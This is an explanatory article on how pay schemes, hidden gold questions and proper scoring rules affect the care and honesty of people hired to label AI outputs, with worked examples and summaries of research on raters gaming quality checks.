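# Incentive design for crowdsourced human labels of AI outputs

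## Why might a paid rater not give an honest, careful label?

Companies that build or test AI systems pay large numbers of people, called raters, to judge what those systems produce. A rater may mark a chatbot's answer as harmful or safe, pick the better of two replies, or say how likely a claim is to be false. Each recorded judgment is called a label. Incentive design here is the study of how pay, scoring rules, markets and games affect the labels, and what would make careful and honest judgment the rater's best choice. Much of the evidence comes from other tasks, such as reading medical images or forecasting, because researchers have run few experiments on safety labels.

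Suppose a rater must mark a chatbot's reply "harmful" or "safe". The user has said that they take warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and asked what would help a sore back. The chatbot suggests ibuprofen, taken with food, and wishes them a quick recovery. The reply is harmful because taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding.

Suppose the rater enters "safe". The employer can't tell from the label alone whether the rater lacked effort, honesty or skill. The rater may have skimmed a polite, sensible-looking reply and clicked without looking anything up. They may have known about the bleeding but entered "safe" anyway, because they expected a reviewer to want that answer or because they wanted to spoil the data. Or they may have read every word but not known that the two drugs interact.

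Pay can directly change a rater's effort and honesty, because the rater chooses both. It cannot directly give a rater knowledge of a subject such as pharmacology, but it can improve skill more slowly. A higher rate attracts nurses and pharmacists, and steady work keeps people long enough to learn. Effort can also sometimes make up for missing knowledge, since a rater who knows no pharmacology may still get the label right if they have a reason to spend five minutes on a drug-interaction website.

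Workers have reported all of these failures. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to a contractor who had trained models for several companies and admitted to sometimes choosing at random and sometimes picking the worst output on purpose. The contractor doubted that it mattered much, since hundreds of other people were rating too. This is one anonymous person, and nobody knows how common such sabotage is. Lack of skill is better documented. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google told an outsourcing firm in December 2024 that its raters should stop skipping prompts that needed specialist knowledge, and should instead rate the parts they understood and add a note. Google answered that raters also judge style and format. Raters don't need medical training for that, but if a rater without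 it labeled the warfarin reply "safe", Google would learn very little about the reply's safety.

### Where the labels go

Anthropic says that workers on outside platforms do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour) for the company. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' published policies, reproduces this passage from the system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 4.8.

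In a safety evaluation, raters label a batch of answers, and the share marked "harmful" becomes a test result. Korn and Welty (2026) point out in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the "ground truth" in such tests usually comes from people, so a benchmark is only as repeatable as its ratings. Developers also commonly use a rater's choices between pairs of replies to fit a reward model, a program that predicts which reply people would prefer. They then train the chatbot to score well on it, so careless choices affect what the chatbot learns to say. A developer may also have one AI model grade a million outputs from another, then check a small sample of the grades against human labels. If the raters skimmed, a grader that misses the same problems they did will pass the check.

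Companies differ in how much weight they say they give any one rating. Google told Engadget that ratings do not directly affect its algorithms, but that in aggregate they help measure how well its systems work.

### Hiring, pay and supervision in 2025 and 2026

AI developers tend to buy this labour from intermediaries. Scale AI, one of the older ones, began with a large workforce of contractors who labelled text and images. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) describes its gradual move to better-paid people with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees. Mercor, a newer rival, has grown large through the same shift. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, or roughly $130 each.

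Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, found that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a rater summarises what the user wanted, then critiques several versions of the reply and scores each from one to seven. OpenAI instructs raters to favour replies that flatter less, use fewer emojis and sound more restrained.

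Pay varies widely. UCLA Anderson Review cites a letter from US legislators that put median pay on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an open marketplace for small online tasks, at an estimated $1.77 an hour. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* mentions more than $50 an hour for some ChatGPT rating, and Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* mentions up to $250 an hour for a dermatologist at Mercor. Rates also vary widely within the same field. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* reports that on 4 December 2026 one platform advertised $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance, while another advertised $24. Advertised rates don't guarantee hours, however. The Pulitzer Center (2025) counted over 5,770 postings by the platform Mindrift in about four months, while people Mindrift had already taken on described waiting weeks or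 months for a task.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, gives the fullest picture of ordinary conditions in the United States. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at the computer for tasks, and only 30% said their employer paid for that time. Fourteen per cent said their employer had made it completely clear what they must do to remain in good standing, and 46% said that several times a week or more they got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The groups recruited through social media and worker networks, so the sample probably over-represents people with grievances, and the percentages aren't reliable rates for the whole workforce. The accounts of particular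 rules are more useful because several of them agree.

Those rules mainly concern time. Of the workers surveyed, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" per task, and more than half of that group said the times were often too short for accurate work. A rater employed by the vendor Telus described having five paid minutes to check for rule-breaking in a video that could last three hours. A communications consultant told bianet, a Turkish news site, that a client sharply cut the time per task, withheld pay for overruns and tripled the number of workers. Her hours then fell from twenty a week to three hours over her final two weeks.

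Vendors supervise raters in several ways. Mercor requires time-tracking software, according to Mint, and removes contractors it catches using AI to do their rating. Senior contractors review the work of junior ones. Telus mixes quality-control tasks into the week. Vendors' automated systems also suspend people who miss a target. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, mostly without pay, and some never learned why. The threat of suspension can make raters careful, but a rater who doesn't know what triggers it has good reason to enter whatever label looks least likely to attract attention. The threat also weakens when raters may lose the job anyway. One of bianet's other interviewees lost a two-year project by email, without notice.

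### Costly effort that the buyer cannot see

Underneath the particular complaints lies a problem that economists call moral hazard. Effort costs the rater time and attention, the benefit goes to the buyer, and the buyer cannot see how much effort went in. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, put this into a small model of a rater who compares reply A with reply B. Let *p* be the share of the population that would prefer A. A careful rater picks A with probability *p*, as if the buyer had drawn one member of the public at random. A careless rater flips a coin. If the rater takes care with a fraction *η* of the items, then

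P(rater picks A) = *ηp* + (1 − *η*)/2 = 1/2 + *η*(*p* − 1/2).

Carelessness pulls every result toward an even split. Suppose 90% of people prefer A on some item, and a rater judges carefully half the time and guesses at random otherwise. That rater picks A with probability 0.7, the same as a careful rater on an item where 70% of people prefer A, so carelessness looks like disagreement in the data.

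How well a buyer can tell careful raters from those who flip a coin depends on the items. If the buyer knows the majority view on each item and 95% of people agree with it, eight items are enough. A careful rater matches the majority on at least seven of them 94% of the time, and a coin-flipper does so less than 4% of the time. If only 60% agree, the buyer needs about 150 items per rater to catch 95% of coin-flippers, and will still fail one careful rater in five. The buyer also can't rely on the trained model's later performance, which Liu and colleagues call an aggregate, delayed and noisy measure of any one rater's work.

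Random labels can come from raters who are tired or out of their depth, not only from those acting in bad faith. But the usual ways of paying make the problem worse. In an invented but plausible example, a vendor pays 50 cents per label. A rater who looks up warfarin and ibuprofen spends three minutes on a label and earns $10 an hour, while a rater who skims spends thirty seconds and earns $60. The vendor would have to refuse to pay for five in six of the skimmed labels before the two earned the same. Flat pay per label also skews the data toward the skimmer, who turns in 120 labels an hour while the careful rater turns in 20, so six-sevenths of their combined labels come from the skimmer.

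Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush but gives raters a reason to work slowly. Employers respond with timers and task limits, and a strict limit turns the hourly wage back into a price per item, as with the Telus rater who gets five paid minutes per video. Other rules bias the label itself. A former worker for Outlier, a platform that Scale AI operates, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about two-hour adversarial tasks that paid nothing unless the worker got the model to misbehave. A worker with ten minutes left and a borderline reply has a strong reason to say the model misbehaved.

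### What counts as a right answer

To pay for accuracy, an employer needs something to compare the label with, and items differ in whether any such thing exists.

Anyone can check some items in a few minutes, such as the warfarin reply or a quotation that a chatbot attributes to a court judgment. Other items would take experts a long time to settle. Whether a chatbot's account of how to culture a dangerous bacterium would help a novice is a factual question, and two microbiologists who disagree at first might well agree after studying it for a week. No employer can pay for a week of expert work on each of ten thousand items, though it might for fifty.

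People also disagree on some items because they value different things. They may differ on whether a joke about a religion is harmful, or whether a chatbot that applauds a user's courage in leaving their spouse is offering kindness or flattery. More study would not settle these questions. Liu and colleagues say that preference items typically have no "true label" for this reason, and Korn and Welty want benchmarks to record the disagreement among raters.

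On items of that last sort, an honest label may not be accurate. A label is honest if it reports the rater's own judgment, but it is accurate only relative to a standard. Somebody has to choose that standard here, and it could be the majority's view, the company's guidelines or the view of the people the joke targets. A devout rater who finds the joke harmful when most people do not is honest but, by the majority standard, wrong. If the employer pays for agreement with the majority, that rater earns more by guessing what others think, and the employer loses the opinion it was paying to collect. The warfarin reply creates no such conflict, because an honest, skilled and careful rater will also be accurate.

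Employers can avoid some of the trouble by asking questions with more checkable answers, such as "Does this reply break rule 4 of the guidelines?" or "What share of users would find this offensive?" Project Lily's instructions work partly like this, since OpenAI has already decided that it wants less flattery. The trouble returns when managers treat an opinion as though it had a correct answer. The former Outlier worker said the projects were subjective but the company liked to call them objective. A reviewer with no background in business had marked down this worker, a business expert, and managers advised doing more tasks to raise the average rather than appealing.

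### Basic terms

Nine more terms recur in the research on paying raters. The examples use either the warfarin reply or a batch of 1,000 test answers that contains it.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | The answer against which an employer scores a label, usually set by experts or a trusted judge | A pharmacist marks the warfarin reply "harmful", and the employer scores raters against that. |
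| Gold question | An item with a known reference answer, hidden among ordinary items to check the rater | The employer slips the warfarin reply into the day's work without saying so. |
| Incentive-compatible | Said of a payment rule under which honest reporting maximises the rater's expected pay, given stated assumptions | A rater who thinks the reply harmful expects to earn more by entering "harmful" than by entering "safe". |
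| Proper scoring rule | A formula that pays for a stated probability so that the true belief earns the highest expected score | A rater who is 70% sure that the reply is harmful does best, on average, by entering 70% and not 100%. |
| Peer prediction | A family of methods that score a rater's report against other raters' reports, without a reference answer | Two raters label the same joke, and each one's pay depends on what the other entered. |
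| Uninformative equilibrium | A situation in which all raters give answers unrelated to the items and none gains by changing alone | Everyone enters "safe" every time, and whoever reads carefully and enters "harmful" loses the bonus for matching. |
| Base rate | The share of all items that truly have the property sought | If 20 of the 1,000 answers are harmful, the base rate is 2%, and a rater who marks everything "safe" unread is right 98% of the time. |
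| Aggregation | Combining several raters' labels of one item into a single label or probability | Three of five raters mark the reply "harmful", so the employer records "harmful", or 60%. |
| Score gaming | Raising one's score or pay in ways that do not make the labels more accurate | Raters share the answers to known gold questions in a group chat. |

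## How do hidden test questions reward care, and how do raters get round them?

Employers cannot see how much effort raters put in, so they most often hide gold questions in the work. Raters who cannot tell which questions are gold have a reason to answer every question carefully.

### Building the test and setting the bonus

The employer first chooses items whose answers are close to certain to serve as gold questions. A joke about religion would be a poor choice, because a "wrong" label might show only that the rater has a different sense of humour. The employer then mixes the gold questions into ordinary work in the same format and on similar subjects. It also spreads the right answers evenly over the options so that raters can't pass by clicking "safe" every time. When the batch comes back, the employer marks the gold questions and pays a bonus to raters who did well enough.

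Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters is Gold*, point to a conflict in choosing how many hidden test questions to use. The set should be small, because experts usually write the answers and raters earn money for labels that add nothing to the data. But raters should rarely see the same question twice, and a small set makes repeats more likely.

In an invented example, a batch has nine items, each with two possible answers. Two are gold questions, and the employer pays a $0.50 bonus only to raters who get both right. A rater who guesses gets both right a quarter of the time, for an expected bonus of 0.25 × $0.50 = $0.125. A careful rater who is right on 90% of items gets both right 81% of the time, for an expected bonus of 0.81 × $0.50 = $0.405. Care therefore adds $0.28 to expected pay, and a rater who cares only about money will take care only if the extra effort is worth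 less than that to them. The $0.28 has to cover all nine items, because the rater doesn't know which two are gold questions. At $10 an hour, it pays for about 100 seconds of extra work, or eleven seconds an item, which is far too little time to look up warfarin and ibuprofen.

The employer can raise the bonus or add gold questions, but more questions help only if the pass mark allows for honest mistakes. Here are the expected bonuses, in cents, when the full bonus stays at 50 cents:

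| Gold questions | Right answers needed | Guesser | 90% accurate rater | Gain from care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25.0 | 45.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 12.5 | 40.5 | 28.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.3 | 36.5 | 30.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.05 | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| 20 | 15 | 1.0 | 49.4 | 48.4 |

If an employer requires ten correct answers out of ten gold questions, a careful rater misses the bonus about two times in three, and care pays less than it does with a single gold question. Requiring fifteen out of twenty works much better, but the employer then pays for twenty labels it doesn't need.

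### How raters respond to a better test

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, work out the general theory of such bonuses. They describe each rater by a commitment parameter, *θ*. In the simplest version it is the share of items treated carefully, the *η* of the earlier coin-flip model. Another version gives each reply a quality score *r* and sets

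P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*θ*(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>))).

At *θ* = 1 the rater is fully attentive, and at *θ* = 0 the rater picks a reply at random. In between, the rater notices large differences between replies but misses small ones, which is probably closer to skimming.

The company estimates *θ* as the value that makes the rater's answers to *n* gold questions most probable. It pays every rater a base wage and adds a fixed bonus if the estimate clears a cut-off. Economists call this a binary contract because the pay has only two levels.

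Adding gold questions improves such a test only slowly, because raters choose their effort after they learn the rule. In the twenty-question example, a rater who eases off from 90% accuracy to 85% still passes 93% of the time and loses less than three cents. The more precise the test, the closer to the cut-off a rater can safely work. If raters' effort were fixed at some level above the cut-off, the chance of wrongly failing one would fall exponentially as *n* grew. Because raters adjust their effort, that chance shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), so four times as many gold questions cut it by slightly more than half.

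The company bears a cost that shrinks at the same slow rate. Raters who dislike uncertain income need higher average pay to accept a bonus they might lose by chance, so the company does worse than if it could see their effort. Since raters keep a small safety margin, the company should also set the cut-off slightly below the level of care it wants.

A linear contract, which pays a small amount for each gold answer instead of a lump sum, does better on this measure. Liu and colleagues showed in *How Humans Help LLMs* that its shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, so using four times as many questions cuts it to a quarter, and that no other contract improves on that rate. The later paper adds that a linear contract gives the company less certain control over how much effort raters choose. Both results apply as *n* grows large, and both assume that raters know the rule, which employers often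 leave unclear.

### Choosing the questions with a reward model

Expert answers are expensive, so Liu and colleagues use a reward model to choose the gold questions. For each pair of replies, the model estimates the probability *p* that people prefer reply A. Its certainty is 2 × |*p* − ½|, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous choice. The company ranks the pairs by certainty and takes the top few dozen, or up to a hundred. Experts can then remove any bad ones.

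On most of the six preference datasets tested, the model matched the recorded preference in more than 90% of the tenth of pairs where its confidence was highest. Even at that accuracy, the experts' check matters, because if one gold answer in ten were wrong, a flawless rater facing two of them would lose the bonus 19% of the time. A reward model may also favour a reply about ibuprofen with high confidence merely because it is polite and fluent, just as a rater who skims does.

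Liu and colleagues then hired 90 raters on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, to pick the safer of two replies. The items came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of often harmful requests with paired replies. Each rater labelled nine pairs, two of which were checks. For 45 raters, the checks were gold questions, on which the reward model gave one reply more than a 99.99% chance of being preferred. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added sentence telling them which reply to select, a common kind of attention check in surveys. All the raters knew that a bonus worth half their base payment depended on a check that looked like the other items.

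Raters who got both real gold questions right were 92.2% accurate on the seven ordinary items, and those who missed at least one were 81.1% accurate, a gap of 11 points. With the instructed checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%, a gap of 7 points. This is weak evidence that real gold questions are better at separating good raters from worse ones. A single item changes a rater's accuracy by 14 points, and by a rough calculation the four-point difference between the gaps would have a standard error of about five points even if each group had split evenly into passes and failures.

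The instructed checks were also slightly unfair. In one, a user wanted to use social media to make a former partner feel bad, and the added sentence told raters to select the reply that explained how to do it. A rater who followed the main instruction and chose the safer reply failed the check.

Liu and colleagues found that two gold questions can help tell good raters from bad on ordinary items that were themselves fairly clear. The researchers had kept only pairs for which a reward model predicted the recorded preference with over 90% confidence. They also take the larger gap to suggest that real gold questions have more influence on how raters behave, but their experiment didn't test that, because every rater could earn the bonus and there was no group without one to compare them with. The raters who passed may have been just as careful without any bonus.

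The evidence that rewards change effort comes from other kinds of work. Liu and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Christopher Harris on human-resources tasks, in which rewards tied to gold questions made workers more accurate. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports experiments with workers who marked objects in images. Testing workers both at the start and regularly afterwards kept quality higher than doing either alone, and adding warnings and bonuses raised it further. Those gold questions were visible, so the improvement may not carry over fully to hidden ones.

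### Checking a rater against themselves

Gold questions don't suit items on which careful people disagree. Suppose 60% of the public prefers reply A, and a careful rater and an expert each pick A with probability 0.6. They agree only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a rater who flips a coin agrees with the expert 50% of the time. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues calculated that an ideal expert would have to inspect between 100 and 500 labels to judge one rater reliably in three of the four preference datasets they examined. A company that has experts check a few hundred of each rater's 1,000 labels every week might as well have the experts do the labelling.

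Their alternative is to show some items twice and see whether the rater gives the same label both times. Let *η* be the share of items the rater treats carefully, as before, and let *δ* be the chance that even a careful rater has no settled view and in effect guesses again the second time. Then

P(same label twice) = 1/2 + *η*(1 − *δ*)/2.

With *δ* at 0.1, a fully careful rater repeats the label 95% of the time and a coin-flipper 50%. These rates don't depend on whether the public splits 60 to 40 or 90 to 10, and nobody has to decide whose preference is right. For example, a devout rater who finds the joke harmful both times passes.

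The check's weakness is that it assumes careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer reply will be perfectly consistent without reading either, and a bonus for consistency gives raters a reason to adopt such a rule. Raters can also repeat their first answer from memory if the second showing comes soon after. Nor can the check detect ignorance, since a rater who doesn't know that warfarin and ibuprofen interact will enter "safe" twice. It works best as a test of attention on matters of taste, with enough time between showings and the replies in a different order.

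### Double or nothing

Unlike the schemes described so far, *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) lets raters answer "I'm not sure" and uses a payment rule meant to make them do so honestly. In the paper's example, the reward starts at 10 cents and there are three gold questions. Each right answer doubles the reward, a skipped question leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. A rater can earn at most 80 cents.

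Doubling the reward for each right answer makes answering worthwhile whenever the rater is more than 50% sure. On an item with two options, raters nearly always are, so the employer needs a higher threshold. Suppose it wants answers only from raters who are at least 75% sure. It starts the reward at 33.75 cents and multiplies it by 4/3 for each right answer, giving 45, 60 and then 80 cents. A rater with confidence *p* and a reward of *x* so far expects *p* × (4/3)*x* from answering and *x* from skipping, so answering pays more only if *p* is above 3/4.

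Losing everything for one mistake looks needlessly harsh, but Shah and Zhou proved that no milder rule will do. They ask only two things: that raters do best by answering above the threshold and skipping below it, and that somebody whose attempted gold answers are all wrong gets the minimum payment, here zero. The proof is short. A rater whose confidence is exactly at the threshold *T* must be indifferent, so

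*T* × (pay if right) + (1 − *T*) × (pay if wrong) = (pay if skipped).

Under the second requirement, a rater who gets one gold question wrong and skips the rest earns nothing. If they instead answer one of the skipped questions, the right-hand side of the equation is zero. Pay cannot be negative, so both payments on the left must also be zero. Repeating this step for each remaining question shows that one wrong answer always reduces the reward to zero. The "pay if wrong" term is therefore zero, and each right answer must multiply the reward by 1/*T*.

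The harshness limits how much guessers are paid. With three two-way gold questions and a maximum of 80 cents, someone who answers at random can expect 10 cents, compared with 40 cents if the employer added up a separate payment for each question. Someone who skips every question still earns 33.75 cents under the harsher rule, and Shah and Zhou proved that no rule can pay such people nothing while making honest skipping worthwhile.

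All this assumes that raters know how confident they are and maximise their expected pay. A 90% accurate rater who answers all three gold questions ends up with nothing 27% of the time, and someone who dislikes that gamble will skip items they could have answered well. Shah and Zhou reply that each task is worth only tens of cents and people do many in a day, so luck evens out. That is reasonable for small online tasks but less so when a rater's weekly pay depends on one score. The rule also treats confidence as fixed, although a rater can raise it with effort. In the 75% example, careful reading raises a rater's expected pay from the 33.75 cents for skipping everything to 58 cents, so it is worthwhile only if the rater values the effort at less than about 25 cents.

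Shah and Zhou tried the scheme on Mechanical Turk with nine tasks, including image annotation and speech recognition. Thirty-five workers did each task under each of three arrangements: ordinary payment per correct answer, the skip rule, and a version with several levels of confidence. When workers could skip, they made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted. Some of that drop is automatic, because people skip questions they find hard. But in the five multiple-choice tasks, majority votes were also more accurate in most cases, often with half the errors or fewer, for the same money or less. They call the experiments preliminary, since workers met the rule too briefly to fully understand it. The ordinary arrangement also had no skip button, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the payment rule rather than the button.

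The skip button may be valuable in itself for safety labels. If a rater with no medical training skips the warfarin reply, a pharmacist can label it instead, whereas a confident "safe" label hides the problem. Google, however, told raters to stop skipping specialist prompts.

### How raters can find the gold questions

Raters who compare the questions they have seen can often work out which are gold, because the same few keep turning up. Checco and colleagues describe a typical job with 100 gold questions and 2,000 ordinary items, each labeled by three people. Every new worker starts with a quiz of ten gold questions and then sees another on each page. After 50 workers have joined, each gold question has appeared an average of five times in the quizzes alone, while an ordinary item appears only three times in the whole job.

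They built a browser plug-in that exploits this. It removes the worker's identity from the page, turns each question into a short digital fingerprint and sends the fingerprints to a shared server. The server counts how often each one has appeared and looks for two groups, rare and frequent. Similar questions have similar fingerprints, so small changes of wording don't hide a repeat. The plug-in doesn't supply answers, but it shows workers the probability that each question is gold, so they can take more care with the likely ones.

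Checco and colleagues tested the attack by replaying the records of two real jobs in which workers had classified sentences from political texts. The simulated workers answered flagged questions as the real workers had and guessed at the rest. In the first job, when gold questions were few or each ordinary item went to few people, workers needed to answer only about two questions in ten without guessing once the plug-in had gathered enough data. In the second, they needed to answer about half. In both jobs, average accuracy on the gold questions stayed above 70%, the level below which the platform would have removed a worker. An employer checking those scores would have found the raters acceptable, even though many of the labels it paid for were random.

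The simulation assumed that all raters colluded, which is unlikely on a large open platform, and that raters who could identify the gold questions would neglect the rest. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, gave a version of the tool to real workers. The workers spent more time on the flagged questions but did not neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work rose. So raters can find gold questions, but there is much less evidence that they would use this knowledge to cheat. The temptation would presumably grow with larger bonuses and tighter time limits.

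Raters don't need software to get round hidden test questions, either. De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2017) point out in *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* that students who grade each other's work can ask whether a classmate also got the app in which a ball passes through a green wall. Raters in a group chat can do the same with a memorable chatbot reply.

### Larger sets, fresher questions and random checks

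The obvious defence is a larger set of gold questions. In a simplified model where each worker labels 30 items, Checco and colleagues found that if more than 16% of the items are gold, the plug-in detects fewer than one in five gold questions once a quarter of the job is done. But they estimated that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% in the first political-text job would add 54% to the cost of the crowd's work. Having more people label each ordinary item, so that ordinary items recur too, also costs money and seemed to help little.

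Employers can address the problem more directly by generating new gold questions from old ones by computer, but they must change the questions enough to alter the fingerprint without making them look odd. They can also choose which gold questions to show based on how often each has already appeared, rather than drawing them at random.

Another defence, perhaps the most attractive, is to keep the same raters for longer. If each rater sees a gold question only once, an employer reuses the questions far less with a few long-serving raters than with a stream of newcomers who all take the opening quiz. Long-serving raters also get better at the work. The abrupt dismissals and long unpaid waits that many raters describe make them harder to keep. *Quality Control Attack Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, a later summary by the same research group, calls the most common countermeasures ineffective in practice,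 so an employer probably shouldn't rely on any one of them.

An employer can also choose the test items after the rater has finished. An expert picks some of the submitted labels at random, answers those items and fines the rater, or withholds a bonus, for mistakes. Raters cannot recognise a question that nobody has chosen yet, and they have no reason to settle on a shared wrong answer, as they might if they were paid for matching each other. The drawback is that each rater must face a high enough chance of a check, so the expert's work grows in proportion to the number of raters. If that chance has to be 5% a week, 1,000 raters require 50 checks a week and 10,000 require 500.

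de Alfaro and colleagues propose a hierarchy to avoid this. The expert checks a few raters at the top, who share one item with each rater below them, and so on down. Each rater loses money for disagreeing with the person above, and the expert's work stays constant however large the crowd becomes. They proved that careful work remains each rater's best choice at every level, given enough capable raters and items with objective answers. That covers the warfarin reply but not the joke.

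### The trouble with testing only clear items

Employers choose clear items so that they can mark raters fairly, but care matters least on those items. Liu and colleagues ask for gold questions that have near-certain answers and follow the same distribution as the ordinary ones. For much preference data, no set can meet both requirements. *How Humans Help LLMs* reports that most pairs in the PKU safety data are close to an even split, so a set of the most certain pairs will look quite unlike the rest.

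How much this matters depends on how raters cut corners. Suppose a rater has *θ* = 0.5 and faces two gold questions, each of which a fully attentive rater would get right 99.99% of the time. If the rater reads half the items properly and flips a coin on the rest, they pass both questions only 56% of the time, so the test has a good chance of catching them. If they skim everything, as in the formula with quality scores, they pass both 98% of the time. Yet on a closer pair, where an attentive rater would pick reply A 75% of the time, they would pick it only 63% of the time. The gold questions would therefore miss the carelessness that damages the difficult labels. They would also miss a rater who has a chatbot do the work, which takes a different kind of planted item to detect.

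An employer that reports accuracy on gold questions as accuracy on the whole batch will therefore usually overstate it. For example, a rater may catch every reply that explains how to smuggle weapons and still wrongly approve the one about ibuprofen.

Harder gold questions would help, but they weaken the bonus. If careful raters get only 75% of them right, taking care raises a rater's expected earnings from the two-question bonus of $0.50 by about 16 cents instead of 28. The employer then needs more questions, a pass mark that allows for honest errors, and experts who can defend each answer. It could pay specialists to settle the answers to fifty difficult items, but raters would soon recognise such a small set. It would do better to retire each item after a few dozen people have seen it, use the results mainly to learn who should label difficult material, and base most of the bonus on the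 clear questions.

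## How can a scoring rule make raters state their real confidence?

A label of "safe" doesn't show how sure the rater was. Suppose three raters without medical training read the warfarin reply, and each thinks there is a 40% chance that it is harmful. All three enter "safe", and the employer records a unanimous verdict on a reply that the raters considered risky. If they had entered 40%, the employer could have sent the reply to a pharmacist. Probabilities also let an employer choose its cut-off later, perhaps blocking replies rated above 10% likely to be harmful in a medical product and above 50% in a game.

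Researchers call such probabilities soft labels. *Eliciting Confidence for Improving Crowdsourced Audio Annotations* (Méndez Méndez, Cartwright and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies in which models trained on ambiguous data did better with soft labels than with yes-or-no ones. But raters need a reason to report their confidence honestly.

### Paying for a probability

A linear rule, which pays raters in proportion to the probability they gave the correct answer, rewards exaggeration. Consider a rater who believes there is a 70% chance that the reference answer is "harmful". If they enter 70%, they get 70 cents if the answer is "harmful" and 30 cents if it is "safe", so they expect 0.7 × $0.70 + 0.3 × $0.30 = $0.58. If they enter 100%, they get $1 or nothing, and expect 0.7 × $1 = $0.70.

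A proper scoring rule removes that temptation, because the true belief earns the highest expected score. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, credits the idea to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. The best-known example is the quadratic rule, which subtracts the square of the rater's error from 1. If *q* is the reported probability of harm, the score is 1 − (1 − *q*)² when the reply is harmful and 1 − *q*² when it is safe. A rater whose true belief is *p* therefore expects

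*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] + (1 − *p*)[1 − *q*²] = 1 − *p* + 2*pq* − *q*² = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)².

The rater controls only the last term. It is zero when *q* equals *p* and lowers the score for any other report, so honesty is the single best choice. For a rater who believes 70%, the two rules compare as follows:

| Report | Quadratic score if harmful | Quadratic score if safe | Expected quadratic score | Expected linear score |
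|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 80% | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The logarithmic rule, which also underlies the most common market scoring rules, pays the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. The expected score is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). Its slope, *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), is zero only when *q* = *p*, so this rule is proper too.

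The two rules differ most near 0% and 100%. Suppose a rater believes that a reply has a 1% chance of being dangerous but enters 0.1%. Compared with entering 80% when the rater believes 70%, this error lowers the rater's expected score half as much under the logarithmic rule and less than a hundredth as much under the quadratic rule. The logarithmic rule therefore suits rare, serious harms better, but a rater who enters 0% and is wrong scores minus infinity. An employer that uses it has to restrict reports to a range such as 1% to 99% and add a constant to keep pay positive.

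### Calibration and the base rate

Raters are calibrated if their probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 70% of the replies they mark as 70% likely to be harmful turn out to be harmful. An employer can check this with gold questions, but it needs many of them. Even with 20 gold questions marked 70%, chance alone typically moves the observed share of harmful replies by about ten points.

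Calibration isn't enough, however. If 2% of replies are harmful, a rater who enters 2% on every item without reading is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify the harmful ones. They also score 0.98 on average under the quadratic rule, so flawless work could raise their pay by only 2%.

The usual remedy is to make half the gold questions harmful, which lowers the best score a rater can get without reading the replies to 0.75. But raters who learn this have a reason to assume that half of all replies are harmful, which would make their probabilities for ordinary items too high. The employer can correct for this by adjusting the odds. A report of 70% means odds of 7 to 3. If only 2% of ordinary replies are harmful, the employer multiplies those odds by 2/98, which gives a probability of about 4.5%. The correction works only if raters have adjusted to the mix of gold questions, which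 the employer would have to test.

### What spoils the result in practice

The proof assumes that raters maximise their expected score, and several ordinary conditions break that assumption.

Some raters dislike risk. Suppose a rater values money by its square root, so that four times the money is worth only twice as much. If this rater's real confidence is 70%, they do best under the quadratic rule by entering about 65%, because moving toward 50% brings the two possible payments closer together.

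A bonus threshold can push raters to overstate their confidence. Suppose an employer pays a bonus only for a quadratic score of at least 0.95. A rater who is 70% confident and enters 70% never earns it, because the highest possible score for that entry is 0.91. If the same rater enters 80%, they earn it seven times in ten. Averaging scores over a batch reduces the problem, but a rater whose average is slightly below the threshold near the end still has a reason to overstate their confidence. A prize for only the top scorer also encourages this.

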